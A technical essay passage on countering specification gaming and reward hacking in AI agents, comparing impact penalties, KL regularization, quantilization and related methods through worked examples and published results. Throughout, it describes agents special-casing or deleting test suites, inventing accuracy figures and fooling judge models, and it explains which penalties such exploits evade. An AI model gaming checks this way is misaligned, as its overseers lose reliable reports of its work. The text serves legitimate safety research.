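Software can make an agent pause whether or not it recognises the danger. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), agents falsely accused of error often damaged correct work. A gate that blocked destructive tool calls until the agent cited evidence or a user confirmed again reduced this over-correction by about 72 percent. A written rule that required evidence but left every tool available reduced it by about 69 percent. Either measure might stop an agent from deleting a test suite, but neither is aimed at an agent that writes special cases for the tests, because that edit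 is reversible.

### Exploits with large and small footprints

In the test-suite example, suppose the grader gives a deleted suite full marks because no test fails, and λ is 0.5. The numbers are again invented.

| Action | Proxy score | Penalty | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest partial fix | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Special-casing the tests | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Deleting the suite | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.55 |

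The penalty stops the destructive exploit because deletion no longer scores better than the honest fix, and with a slightly higher λ it would score worse. But the agent now special-cases the tests, because that edit changes no more of the world than the honest fix does.

A heavier penalty doesn't help, because it rules out the honest fix before it rules out the exploit. If doing nothing has a score and a penalty of 0, the honest fix stops being better than doing nothing at λ = 6. Special-casing still has a net score of 0.4 at that point, and it remains better than doing nothing until λ reaches 10.

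Calibrated Collective Oversight could do better here, because its overseers can read the code as well as measure how much has changed. If they found the special cases suspicious, the penalty for adding them would rise. At λ = 0.5, the penalty would have to exceed 0.9 for the honest fix to score higher. The overseers would then be acting as monitors, and the outcome would depend on whether they could recognise the exploit.

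Gaming has a large impact when it destroys files, spends money, disables controls or reaches outside systems, as in the Hugging Face break-in. Many recorded exploits have much less impact, and some change less than honest work would. The agent in Thaman's study that invented its accuracy figures left behind less than an honest agent would have by training and saving a real model. If the baseline is doing nothing, the customer service agents that withheld rating forms would incur no penalty for that exploit, but they would incur one for sending the forms.

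An impact penalty can also make gaming harder to notice by steering an agent from an obvious exploit, such as deleting the tests, to a subtle one. But the subtle exploit does less damage, and the tests are still there when someone discovers it. This is closer to what Turner and colleagues intended. They assumed that designers would often specify the wrong reward at first, and they wanted agents to leave the world in a state where correcting the reward would still do some good.

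## KL regularization during training

KL regularization penalizes a policy for moving away from a reference policy, regardless of how the change affects the world. The usual justification is that a learned reward is most accurate on outputs like those it was trained on, so a policy that stays close to the reference has fewer errors to exploit.

### The objective

Write π(y) for the probability that the trained policy produces output y, and π_ref(y) for the probability that the reference policy does. The KL divergence between them is

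KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the policies are identical and positive otherwise. Training then maximizes

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where r is the reward, E is the average over the policy's outputs, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A language model writes its output one token, or short piece of text, at a time. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, training software often estimates the penalty token by token, from the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models assign.

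The penalty also prevents what Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call distribution collapse. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, they point out that with β = 0 the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs. If there is only one, the model produces it every time. This would happen even if the reward perfectly measured what people wanted, so it is a separate problem from gaming.

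### The policy that training aims for

The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is best, take logarithms and rearrange to get r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for r in the objective makes the π_ref terms cancel, which leaves

β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

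Korbak and colleagues interpret this formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence from the reward, and π* is the posterior. The smaller β is, the more strongly the reward counts as evidence. This interpretation explains where the penalty comes from and why it preserves the model's fluency and variety. But it doesn't make the reward more accurate, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model is always a proxy whose errors a language model can exploit.

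### The test suite under a KL penalty

In the invented test-suite example, the reference policy games the tests in 10 percent of attempts. A gamed attempt scores 1.0 and an honest partial repair scores 0.6. The optimal policy's odds of gaming are the reference policy's odds, 1 to 9, multiplied by exp(0.4/β). At β = 0.4, that factor is about 2.72, which raises the odds to 0.30 and the gaming rate to 23 percent.

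| Policy | Gaming (%) | KL (nats) | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 10 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Optimum at β = 0.4 | 23 | 0.07 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 86 | 1.58 | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| Always games | 100 | 2.30 | 1.00 | 0 |

(These figures count only the split between honest and gamed attempts. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that the full divergence adds terms for changes within each group, but they are zero here because all the attempts in a group earn the same reward.)

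Even a policy that always games the specification has a KL divergence of only ln 10, or 2.30 nats, from the reference policy, because the reference policy already games it one time in ten. No value of the KL coefficient β makes the optimal policy game less often than the reference policy, and holding the gaming rate to 11 percent would require a β of about 3.8.

A penalty that strong would also prevent most of the improvement the designer wanted. Suppose that one in 100 of the reference policy's honest attempts repairs the whole fault and scores 1.0, the same as a gamed attempt. The formula multiplies the probabilities of attempts with equal scores by the same factor, so there are ten gamed attempts for every complete repair whatever β is.

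KL regularization works much better against rare exploits. If the reference policy gamed the tests only once in 10,000 attempts, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 would game them about 0.5 percent of the time instead of 86 percent, and a policy that always gamed them would have a KL divergence of 9.2 nats from the reference. The designer still has to choose β carefully, because at β = 0.03 the optimal policy would game the tests 98 percent of the time.

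### Overoptimization of reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a policy moves away from its starting point. Because human labels were too expensive for an experiment of this size, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with the gold model, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. Finally, they trained policies on the proxy scores and used the gold score as the true value.

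The gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each set-up. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and beyond that further training makes the responses worse. Larger proxy models and more preference data both gave better gold scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model.

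Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy. The penalty made the gold score settle earlier, much as stopping the training early would have. It also let the policy reach a higher proxy score at the same distance with no measurable gain in the gold score, so they left it out of their other experiments. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings, and the models they used are now several generations old.

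Having the same effect as early stopping is still useful, provided the designer knows where to stop. Outside an experiment nobody sees the gold score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer some guidance by relating the distance to the amount of preference data. In their model, the largest possible improvement in true reward grows roughly as

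√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. Once K exceeds roughly log M, a larger budget brings no further benefit and risks overoptimization. The logarithm makes data an expensive way to buy distance, since ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats. Tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons fitted the formula closely, although the theory treats the true rewards of responses as independent draws from a bell curve.

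A KL limit is a crude control on an agent, however. Gao and colleagues note that a very small but well-targeted change to a policy can substantially alter its behaviour. KL divergence adds up over the tokens of a run, so a limit of 0.001 nats per token allows 5 nats over 5,000 tokens, more than twice the divergence needed to game the invented test suite every time.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

The gold score in these experiments peaked and then fell, but a policy could in principle gain an enormous proxy score while hardly moving from the reference policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether this can happen depends on how often extreme errors occur in the reward. They write the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error.

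The tail of a distribution describes how quickly very large values become rare. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, the chance of exceeding t falls at least as fast as some exponential function of t. In a heavy-tailed distribution, it falls more slowly than any exponential. Stock-market returns are heavy-tailed, so a single day's gain or loss can outweigh months of ordinary trading.

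Their proof constructs a policy that behaves like the reference policy except that it produces outputs with errors above t with probability c/t. Those outputs are worth more than t each, so they raise the average proxy score by about c or more. The KL cost is approximately

(c/t) · log((c/t)/P(X > t))

where P(X > t) is the reference policy's own chance of such an error. The table gives the cost of gaining at least about 10 points in this way, for a heavy tail where P(X > t) = 1/t³ and a light one where it is e⁻ᵗ.

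| Size of error, t | How often the policy produces it | KL cost, heavy tail (nats) | KL cost, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, the KL divergence needed to reach a target average proxy score shrinks towards zero as the policy uses more extreme outputs, because it needs them less often and they were not extraordinarily rare to begin with. If the error is light-tailed, outputs become rarer as fast as their proxy scores rise, so the divergence needed stays well above zero. The target can be any number, so a heavy-tailed error allows an unlimited proxy score with almost no KL divergence.

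Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the true value V is light-tailed, its average stays close to the reference policy's when the KL divergence is close to zero. The policy therefore does essentially no better than the reference policy on what the designer wanted, however high its proxy score.

If the error X and the true value V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, reducing β raises the true value without limit. But Kwa and colleagues expect real reward models to violate the independence assumption. In their example, the error averages zero at every level of true value but occurs only on mediocre outputs, so selecting for very high proxy scores selects mediocre outputs.

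To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, a Pythia 1.4B-based model and Starling 7B-alpha. Scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. Most results on random text also looked light-tailed, though one plot for Starling was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling scored unusually highly. Producing the best sequence 1 percent of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

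These models therefore seem safe from the catastrophic version. But Gao and colleagues saw true value fall in a similar setting, and Kwa and colleagues attribute that fall to errors that depend on the true value. The measurements also cover whole scores instead of errors alone, and the search may have missed extreme scores.

A test suite can't produce catastrophic Goodhart, because its score has a maximum and a bounded score has no heavy tail. But as the invented example shows, an agent can still lose nearly all the true value with a KL divergence of 1.58 nats from the reference policy, by using an exploit that the reference policy already used fairly often. Catastrophic Goodhart is more relevant to agents with open-ended rewards, such as trading profits.

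### Flatter solutions and pessimistic rewards

If distance from the reference policy is a poor guide to where a reward goes wrong, a designer can look for a better one. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the steepness of the reward. Their method, gradient regularization, maximizes

J − γ‖∇J‖²

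where J is the average proxy score, ∇J is its gradient, which measures how sharply J changes as the weights change, and γ is the strength of the penalty. The idea is that an exploit often depends on a narrow quirk of the grader, so a small change to the output loses the reward. A good answer usually stays good when slightly reworded.

They compared the methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using either a rule that checked the answer or a small language model as judge. The table shows the percentage of test problems that the trained models solved.

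| Grader and size of trained model | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 0.5 billion | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rule, 1.5 billion | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The bottom row is the best evidence here for the KL penalty. The larger model solved 37.5 percent of the problems before training, and unregularized training on the judge's scores left it able to solve almost none of them. In a run with the smaller model, the outputs filled with brackets and invented HTML tags that fooled the judge. With a rule that was much harder to exploit, the KL penalty only hindered the model.

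Gradient regularization did better in all four comparisons and took little extra computing time. However, its theory assumes continuous outputs, but text is discrete. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method may favour an exploit that is itself flat. Special-casing a test suite might be one, since many different versions of the code would earn full marks.

They also tested reference resets, which keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. On a summarization task, the resets raised a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.2 to 78.1 percent, as judged by a gold reward model. Resets improved three of the four models tested but slightly lowered the fourth's score.

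Resetting the reference policy weakens the constraint to stay near the original model, though. After i rounds of training to the optimum, the policy is the same as under a single penalty of weight β/i. On the invented test suite, four rounds at β = 0.4 would give the same 86 percent gaming rate as β = 0.1. In the experiments, using a smaller β didn't match the benefit of resets, so Ackermann and colleagues attribute that benefit to the flatter solutions reached through the extra training.

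Another approach is to correct the reward model. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sample 64 responses to a prompt, select the one with the highest reward, and train the reward model to score it lower relative to a reference response. They also train the reward model to keep predicting the original human preferences, which prevents it from lowering every score. As a result, outputs keep a high score only if the preference data support it.

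They then trained 1-billion-parameter models to write summaries and had a language model compare the results with human summaries.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate (%) | KL from reference policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2 | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2 | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0 | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8 | 114.0 |

The pessimistic reward prevented the collapse without any KL penalty, but on summarization it beat the ordinary reward with a penalty by only 0.6 points. The advantage was larger on a second task, writing positive film reviews, at 98.3 against 91.8. A policy 114 nats from the reference could write summaries just as good as those from a policy 9 nats away, so distance is a warning sign rather than a harm in itself.

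This method can penalize only exploits that appear in its samples. An exploit that the sampling policy used once in 10,000 attempts would appear in about 0.6 percent of batches of 64.

### Who still uses a KL term

Developers of reasoning models and agents no longer agree on whether to keep the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues report that the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it for stable training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the penalty but corrects a bias in the KL estimate and varies the penalty's strength by subject. For mathematics, a weak penalty or none can give better results.

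Smaller experiments suggest why developers may want to drop the KL penalty. In *AGPO* (2026), a mathematics model solved 30.1 percent of the problems in one competition set without the penalty and 28.5 percent with β = 0.001. But performance without the penalty declined noticeably when training continued for hundreds of steps. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026), which trained agents for long exchanges, found that the penalty made no noticeable difference to training.

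Other agent developers have kept the KL penalty. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) includes a KL term in its objective for agents that use tools. *GUI-Libra* (2026) makes a stronger case for the penalty in agents that operate graphical interfaces. Without it, the policy's choices narrowed prematurely, and scores on recorded steps became less predictive of whether the agent could complete live tasks.

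Developers mostly say they use the KL penalty to keep training stable and preserve existing skills. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that without the penalty (β = 0), nothing in the objective ties the policy to its original model, so it may forget what it knew. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a model for materials science, uses the penalty to guard against language deterioration and format drift, as well as "exploitative outputs".

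A KL term in a technical report may measure distance from something other than the starting model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalizes distance from a recent snapshot of the policy, and found that removing the term made training collapse when reward came only at the end of a task. This penalty limits how fast the policy changes, but not how far it eventually moves from the starting model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses KL divergence to pull one model towards several specialist models already trained with reinforcement learning, so the term would help pass on any exploit a specialist had learned.

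## Whether a KL penalty binds in situations the agent meets at run time

A KL penalty applies to a language-model agent only during training. If the agent later opens a folder unlike any in its training tasks, training never penalized the difference between the trained policy and the reference policy in that situation.

A KL penalty applied during training may still constrain the agent at run time, because the same weights produce its behaviour in every context. A policy that training kept close to the reference policy on thousands of tasks may also stay close to it on a new one. Even then, there are reasons to doubt that this closeness would prevent gaming.

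### When the reference policy would game too

The penalty compares what two policies do in the same context, so it does not penalize an exploit that the reference policy would also choose there. In the invented test-suite example, before the agent reads the grading script, a policy that always games is 2.30 nats from the reference policy. Once the script is in context, the reference policy games 60 percent of the time. A trained policy that games equally often in that context is 0 nats from the reference, and one that always games is only ln(1/0.6), or 0.51, nats away. At β = 0.4, reading the script raises the optimal policy's gaming rate from 23 to 80 percent.

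The penalty is therefore weakest in contexts where the reference model is already likely to game. How much this matters depends on how often real reference models game. In the four pairs that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared, the model gamed less before reasoning training than after it, so there is some restraint to preserve. But existing models also gamed text gridworlds they had never trained on, and a penalty would preserve that tendency too.

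### One decisive choice in a long run

The chain rule for KL divergence splits the divergence over a whole run into contributions from single tokens:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σₜ E[KL(π(·|x₍<t₎) ‖ π_ref(·|x₍<t₎))]

Here x₍<t₎ is everything in the context before token t, and E is the average over the trained policy's runs. Tool outputs add nothing to the KL divergence, because both policies have the same tools.

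Suppose one token in a 5,000-token run decides whether the agent games the tests. If the trained policy always chooses to game them at that token, the reference policy does so 10 percent of the time, and the two agree everywhere else, that token contributes 2.30 nats to the KL divergence and the rest contribute none. The average is 0.00046 nats per token.

Whether this dilution weakens the penalty depends on whether the objective subtracts the summed KL or the average per token. With the sum, the penalty for always gaming is 0.92 at β = 0.4, which exceeds the 0.36 that gaming adds to the average proxy score, however long the run. With the average, the penalty is about 0.0002 and hardly matters. A developer who watches only average KL would also miss the change.

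Real training does concentrate its effects in a small share of tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared models' next-token probabilities before and after reinforcement learning on competition mathematics. The probabilities barely changed at more than 83 percent of positions in a model trained without a KL term, and at more than 98 percent in a more tightly constrained one. Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the original model's answers progressively recovered the performance gain, and inserting a similarly small number of the original model's tokens into the trained model's answers erased it. The experiment concerned honest problem-solving, but an exploit could also depend on a few tokens.

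### A reference policy that imitates people

The reference policy usually stands in for people the designer trusts. Nobody can write down a careful programmer's policy, so developers train a model to predict what such programmers write, then keep the agent close to that model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that keeping the agent close to the model doesn't keep it close to the people.

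KL divergences don't add up as ordinary distances do. Suppose the trusted programmers never game a test suite, and the model gives gaming a probability of 1 in 1,000. The programmers' divergence from the model is only 0.001 nats, so the model predicts them very well. An agent that always games the suite has a divergence of 6.9 nats from the model but an infinite divergence from the programmers, because it does something they never do.

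Cohen and colleagues prove that a good predictor must leave room of this sort in new situations. Their theorem concerns an ideal predictor, which considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator and gives a hypothesis less weight the longer the program needed to state it. Take any hypothesis that fits the data so far. A second hypothesis agrees with it until some event E that has never happened, and from then on picks whatever actions earn nearly the most reward. The two have made identical predictions, so the data can't separate them. The second just needs a longer program, by about

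Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d

bits. K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, U is the reward to be maximized, and d is a small constant. The remaining term, vξ, is the level of reward the agent aims for multiplied by the probability that the predictor gave to the history so far. The predictor must give the second hypothesis at least 2^−Δ of the weight of the first. An agent that waits for E and then pursues reward therefore diverges from the predictor by no more than about Δ bits. If Δ were 20, that would be 14 nats, paid once, however long the agent went on afterwards.

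More training data helps very little. It can leave fewer simple events without precedent, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The theorem assumes an ideal predictor that nobody can build, and it proves that a suitable policy exists, not that training would find it. The result is also worrying only if near-maximal reward is bad, and on a test suite a complete honest repair earns the maximum too. But one assumption favors KL regularization, namely that the limit still applies when the new event occurs. An ordinary training penalty no longer applies by then.

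Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B. One copy played a student, and an agent based on the same model played a teacher who earned reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment. A constant penalty per token was hard to tune because either the reward outweighed it or the agent learned nothing. They instead built the policy so that its total KL divergence could not exceed 10 or 20 nats in a conversation of 256 tokens.

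With 20 nats of KL divergence from the reference policy, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so the agent received a steady reward when both stayed silent. Most of the divergence came from the first few replies, because the reference policy would also tend to stay silent given the transcript after that point. Agents with 10 nats did this less reliably. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, preferred the original model's teaching to that of the 10-nat agents in 85 percent of comparisons, and to that of the 20-nat agents in 89 percent.

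Making the conversation longer while keeping the budget fixed lowered the average divergence per token, but it did not make silence rarer, and with a budget of 20 nats it made silence more common. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should think about total divergence, not divergence per token.

This is good evidence that an agent can use a small KL budget to start a lasting change. It is weaker evidence about new situations, because the researchers tested the agents in the same kind of conversation they had trained in. The sample was also small, with three agents at 20 nats and three at 10, after the researchers discarded a fourth that had learned to earn much less reward.

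Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference policy as a remedy. It gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis about the demonstrator assigns to it. If one of these hypotheses implies that the demonstrator would never game, gaming gets a probability of zero, and no policy with a finite KL divergence from the reference policy can do it. The lowest probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. Cohen and colleagues leave open how to approximate this for a language model.

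### The situations a policy reaches

An agent can also game more often because it comes across exploits more often, even if it responds to them the same way as before. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a run has 200 steps. At each step, the reference policy opens the grading script with probability 0.1 percent and the trained policy with probability 1 percent. Both game 60 percent of the time if they have read the script and 10 percent if they haven't.

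Although the two policies never differ by more than 0.014 nats at a step, the trained policy reads the script in 87 percent of runs instead of 18 percent, and its exploit rate is 53 percent instead of 19 percent. The total divergence is about 1.2 nats, so a limit on the total would restrict this drift, while a limit on the average would have little effect on it.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes penalizing the difference between the trained and reference policies' occupancy measures, which record how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. In one example, the proxy reward for a simulated insulin controller puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The trained controller gives only slightly less insulin than the reference controller at each step, so their action probabilities are similar. Over time, however, the patient's glucose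 moves far outside the healthy range.

Their theorem assumes that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation r across the situations that the reference policy visits. It then guarantees that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

with each gain measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. The χ² divergence compares the occupancy measures and is much harsher than KL on rare situations. A state that the trained policy visits 100 times as often as the reference policy enters χ² through the ratio, 100, but enters KL only through its logarithm, 4.6. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. If the same proxy gain took a χ² of 4, the guarantee would allow a fall of 0.25.

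The invented test suite doesn't meet the theorem's condition, because the reference policy's gamed attempts score higher than its honest ones but are worth less, which makes the correlation −1. The theorem doesn't apply when most of a reference policy's high scores come from gaming.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can give such a guarantee in general. The table shows the true reward (higher is better) in four of their experiments.

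| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on action probabilities | χ² on visited states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The ordinary KL penalty prevented the collapse every time, but it brought little or no improvement on the reference policy in the pandemic and glucose tasks. In the glucose task, most of the advantage in the last column comes from comparing visited states, since a KL penalty on occupancy measures reached −48.9. Each figure uses the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, but a designer normally couldn't see the true reward.

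For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, because the policy doesn't affect which prompts it receives. An agent's commands determine what it reads next, so Laidlaw and colleagues expect the penalties to differ for agents that use tools. They did not test such an agent. Their method trains a second network to tell the two policies' situations apart, but almost every command-line transcript is unique, so a designer would first have to decide which features matter.

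### What carries over from a well-behaved reference

Supporters of the penalty can argue that the trained policy starts with the reference policy's restraint and keeps most of it if training changes little. The measurements in *Sparse but Critical* give this some support, since most token probabilities also stayed the same on science questions. But restraint could depend on the few tokens whose probabilities did change.

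*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) examined inheritance in a model small enough that every answer's probability could be calculated exactly. The model had about 100,000 parameters and multiplied single digits, and for each of 64 problems the grader accepted one wrong answer as well as the right one. The optimal policy would keep the reference policy's ratio of wrong to right answers among those the grader accepts. Practical training, which takes small steps on weights shared by all the problems, did not keep that ratio.

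Wrong answers initially made up 12.8 percent of accepted answers. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, that share fell to 2.5 percent, because the same answer was penalized on the other 63. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64 problems, the share ended at 16.0 percent, although results varied widely across the ten repetitions and the learning rate affected whether the share rose at all. This pattern did not appear when each problem had its own copy of the model.

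Training on some contexts can therefore make an exploit more or less likely in others. By the same mechanism, an exploit that works in most training environments might become more likely in an environment the penalty never covered. This extrapolates from a very small model, and Li and colleagues did not test new problems.

The best support for the reply comes from work on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that KL regularization suppressed this spread, but that a little further training without the penalty let the misalignment generalize. The penalty also made it much harder for the model to learn harmless tasks that differed from its previous behaviour.

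### Enforcing the limit while decoding

A designer can also enforce the KL limit at run time by adjusting the token probabilities as the model writes. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) describes the general problem as maximizing reward within a fixed KL distance of a base policy whose weights don't change. The best policy has the same exponential form as in training, but software approximates it by sampling from the base policy and scoring the samples.

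*Anchored Decoding* (2026) uses a run-time limit on divergence to address copyright. It gives a model a budget for diverging from a safer model, allocates the budget step by step, and guarantees that the whole output stays within it. The same design could anchor an agent to a model that rarely games its specification. The limit would then apply in every context the agent meets, including those absent from training.

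Software that limits KL divergence at run time would not solve the problem of a reference policy that also games. Suppose it allows 0.5 nats at the decisive token. That holds the probability of gaming to about 50 percent before the agent reads the grading script but allows more than 99 percent afterwards, because the reference policy is then more likely to game too. The software could keep the maximum at 50 percent by calculating the reference policy's probabilities with the script removed from its context. But someone would have to know which text to remove, and a designer who knew that could usually have hidden the script in the first place.

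Long runs also remain a difficulty. For two methods that steer each token towards reward, *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) proves that the divergence is at most TB/β, where T is the length of the response and B is the highest possible reward. With B = 1, β = 0.1 and 5,000 tokens, the bound is 50,000 nats, which is too high to be a practical limit.

A designer who can measure harm may not need to choose how far a policy can move from the reference policy. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use data from a safe reference policy to calculate how aggressively a new policy may act while keeping risk within a limit the user sets. Their guarantee holds for finite samples, and they tested the method on question answering and biomolecular engineering. To use it against specification gaming, a designer would need a harm measure that detects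 exploits the grader misses.

### The missing measurement

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared run-time exploit rates in new environments between models that differ only in whether they were trained with a KL penalty. The closest results come from the training tasks or similar ones.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* applies a KL penalty to the prompt tokens but not to the response. On three tasks, this kept exploit rates below 3 percent, while standard training produced rates of up to 100 percent. Accuracy stayed the same or improved. The result suggests that preserving how a model represents a task may matter more than restricting its answers, but it doesn't show what the model would do with an unfamiliar exploit.

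*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) trained models on coding problems with the models' own certainty as the reward. A KL coefficient of 0.005 slowed the resulting collapse but didn't prevent it. Ackermann and colleagues also compared training with and without a penalty, but on school mathematics, where the test problems resembled the training ones. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) includes coding runs with and without a KL term, but the two groups started from different checkpoints and sampled different numbers of attempts.

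A direct test would train copies of one model on the same tasks and rewards, with several values of the penalty coefficient β, including zero. Researchers should stop training some of the unpenalized copies early, at the same KL divergence from the reference model as the penalized ones, because Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted much like early stopping. They would then freeze the weights and give every copy, along with the reference model, tasks whose exploits never appeared in training. Planting the exploits, as Roth and colleagues did, would let the researchers reliably count how often each model uses them. Half of the runs should let the agent read the grading script.

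Distinguishing an exploit rate of 10 percent from one of 15 percent would take about 700 runs per model, and each kind of training would need to be repeated several times. The researchers should also measure the divergence from the reference model at the step where each agent chooses between the exploit and honest work. If the penalized copies stay close to the reference model there and game less than the copies that stopped early, the penalty binds beyond its training contexts. If they stay close but game just as often, the reference model itself games, and a stronger penalty would preserve that behavior.

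## Quantilization

A quantilizer picks at random from the better-scoring actions that a fixed model proposes. Because the model stays fixed, a quantilizer can work at run time, unlike a KL penalty applied in training.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, introduced quantilization in *Quantilizers* (2016). MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a system tasked with making money on the stock market, which might crash the market because its objective doesn't mention crashes. The strategies that score highest under an incomplete objective are often ones people would rarely use, so limiting the agent to fairly ordinary actions should exclude most of them.

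### The rule and its guarantee

Let π_ref(a) be the probability that the reference policy takes action a. The quantilizer ranks the actions by proxy score and goes down the list until the actions it has covered make up a share q of the reference policy's probability. It then samples from those actions in the same proportions as the reference policy would. An action above the cutoff has probability

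Q(a) = π_ref(a)/q

and an action below it has none. (An action that straddles the cutoff gets whatever probability is left over.) At q = 1 the quantilizer is the same as the reference policy, and as q approaches 0 it turns into a maximizer. The share q is a share of probability, not of the number of actions. A thousand strange, high-scoring actions take up almost none of the top tenth if the reference policy almost never takes them.

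Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which may be zero but not negative. No action is more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so

Σₐ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σₐ (π_ref(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) Σₐ π_ref(a)c(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the reference policy's. This factor is 10 when q = 0.1 and 100 when q = 0.01. The designer only needs to know that the reference policy does little harm on average, not which actions are harmful.

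Taylor also proved that no other rule with this guarantee achieves a higher expected proxy score. A rule that keeps the expected cost within 1/q times the reference policy's for every possible cost function can't give any action a probability above π_ref(a)/q, because all the harm might come from that action. Under this cap, a rule gets the highest expected score by giving the best-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probability runs out, which is what a quantilizer does. Quantilization is therefore optimal for a designer who knows nothing about where the harm lies, but a designer who can recognise some of the exploits can do better by excluding them.

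The cap limits rare disasters more strictly than a KL limit does. In one heavy-tailed case of catastrophic Goodhart, a policy produced errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of only 0.0003 nats. The reference policy would produce such an error once in 10¹⁸ outputs, so a 0.1-quantilizer could produce one at most once in 10¹⁷.

### The test suite again

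In the invented test-suite example, gamed attempts score 1.0 and honest partial repairs score 0.6, so every gamed attempt ranks above every honest one. With q = 0.5, the quantilizer samples from the top half of the reference policy's attempts. That half contains the 10 percent of all attempts that game the tests and another 40 percent that don't, so the gaming rate is 20 percent.

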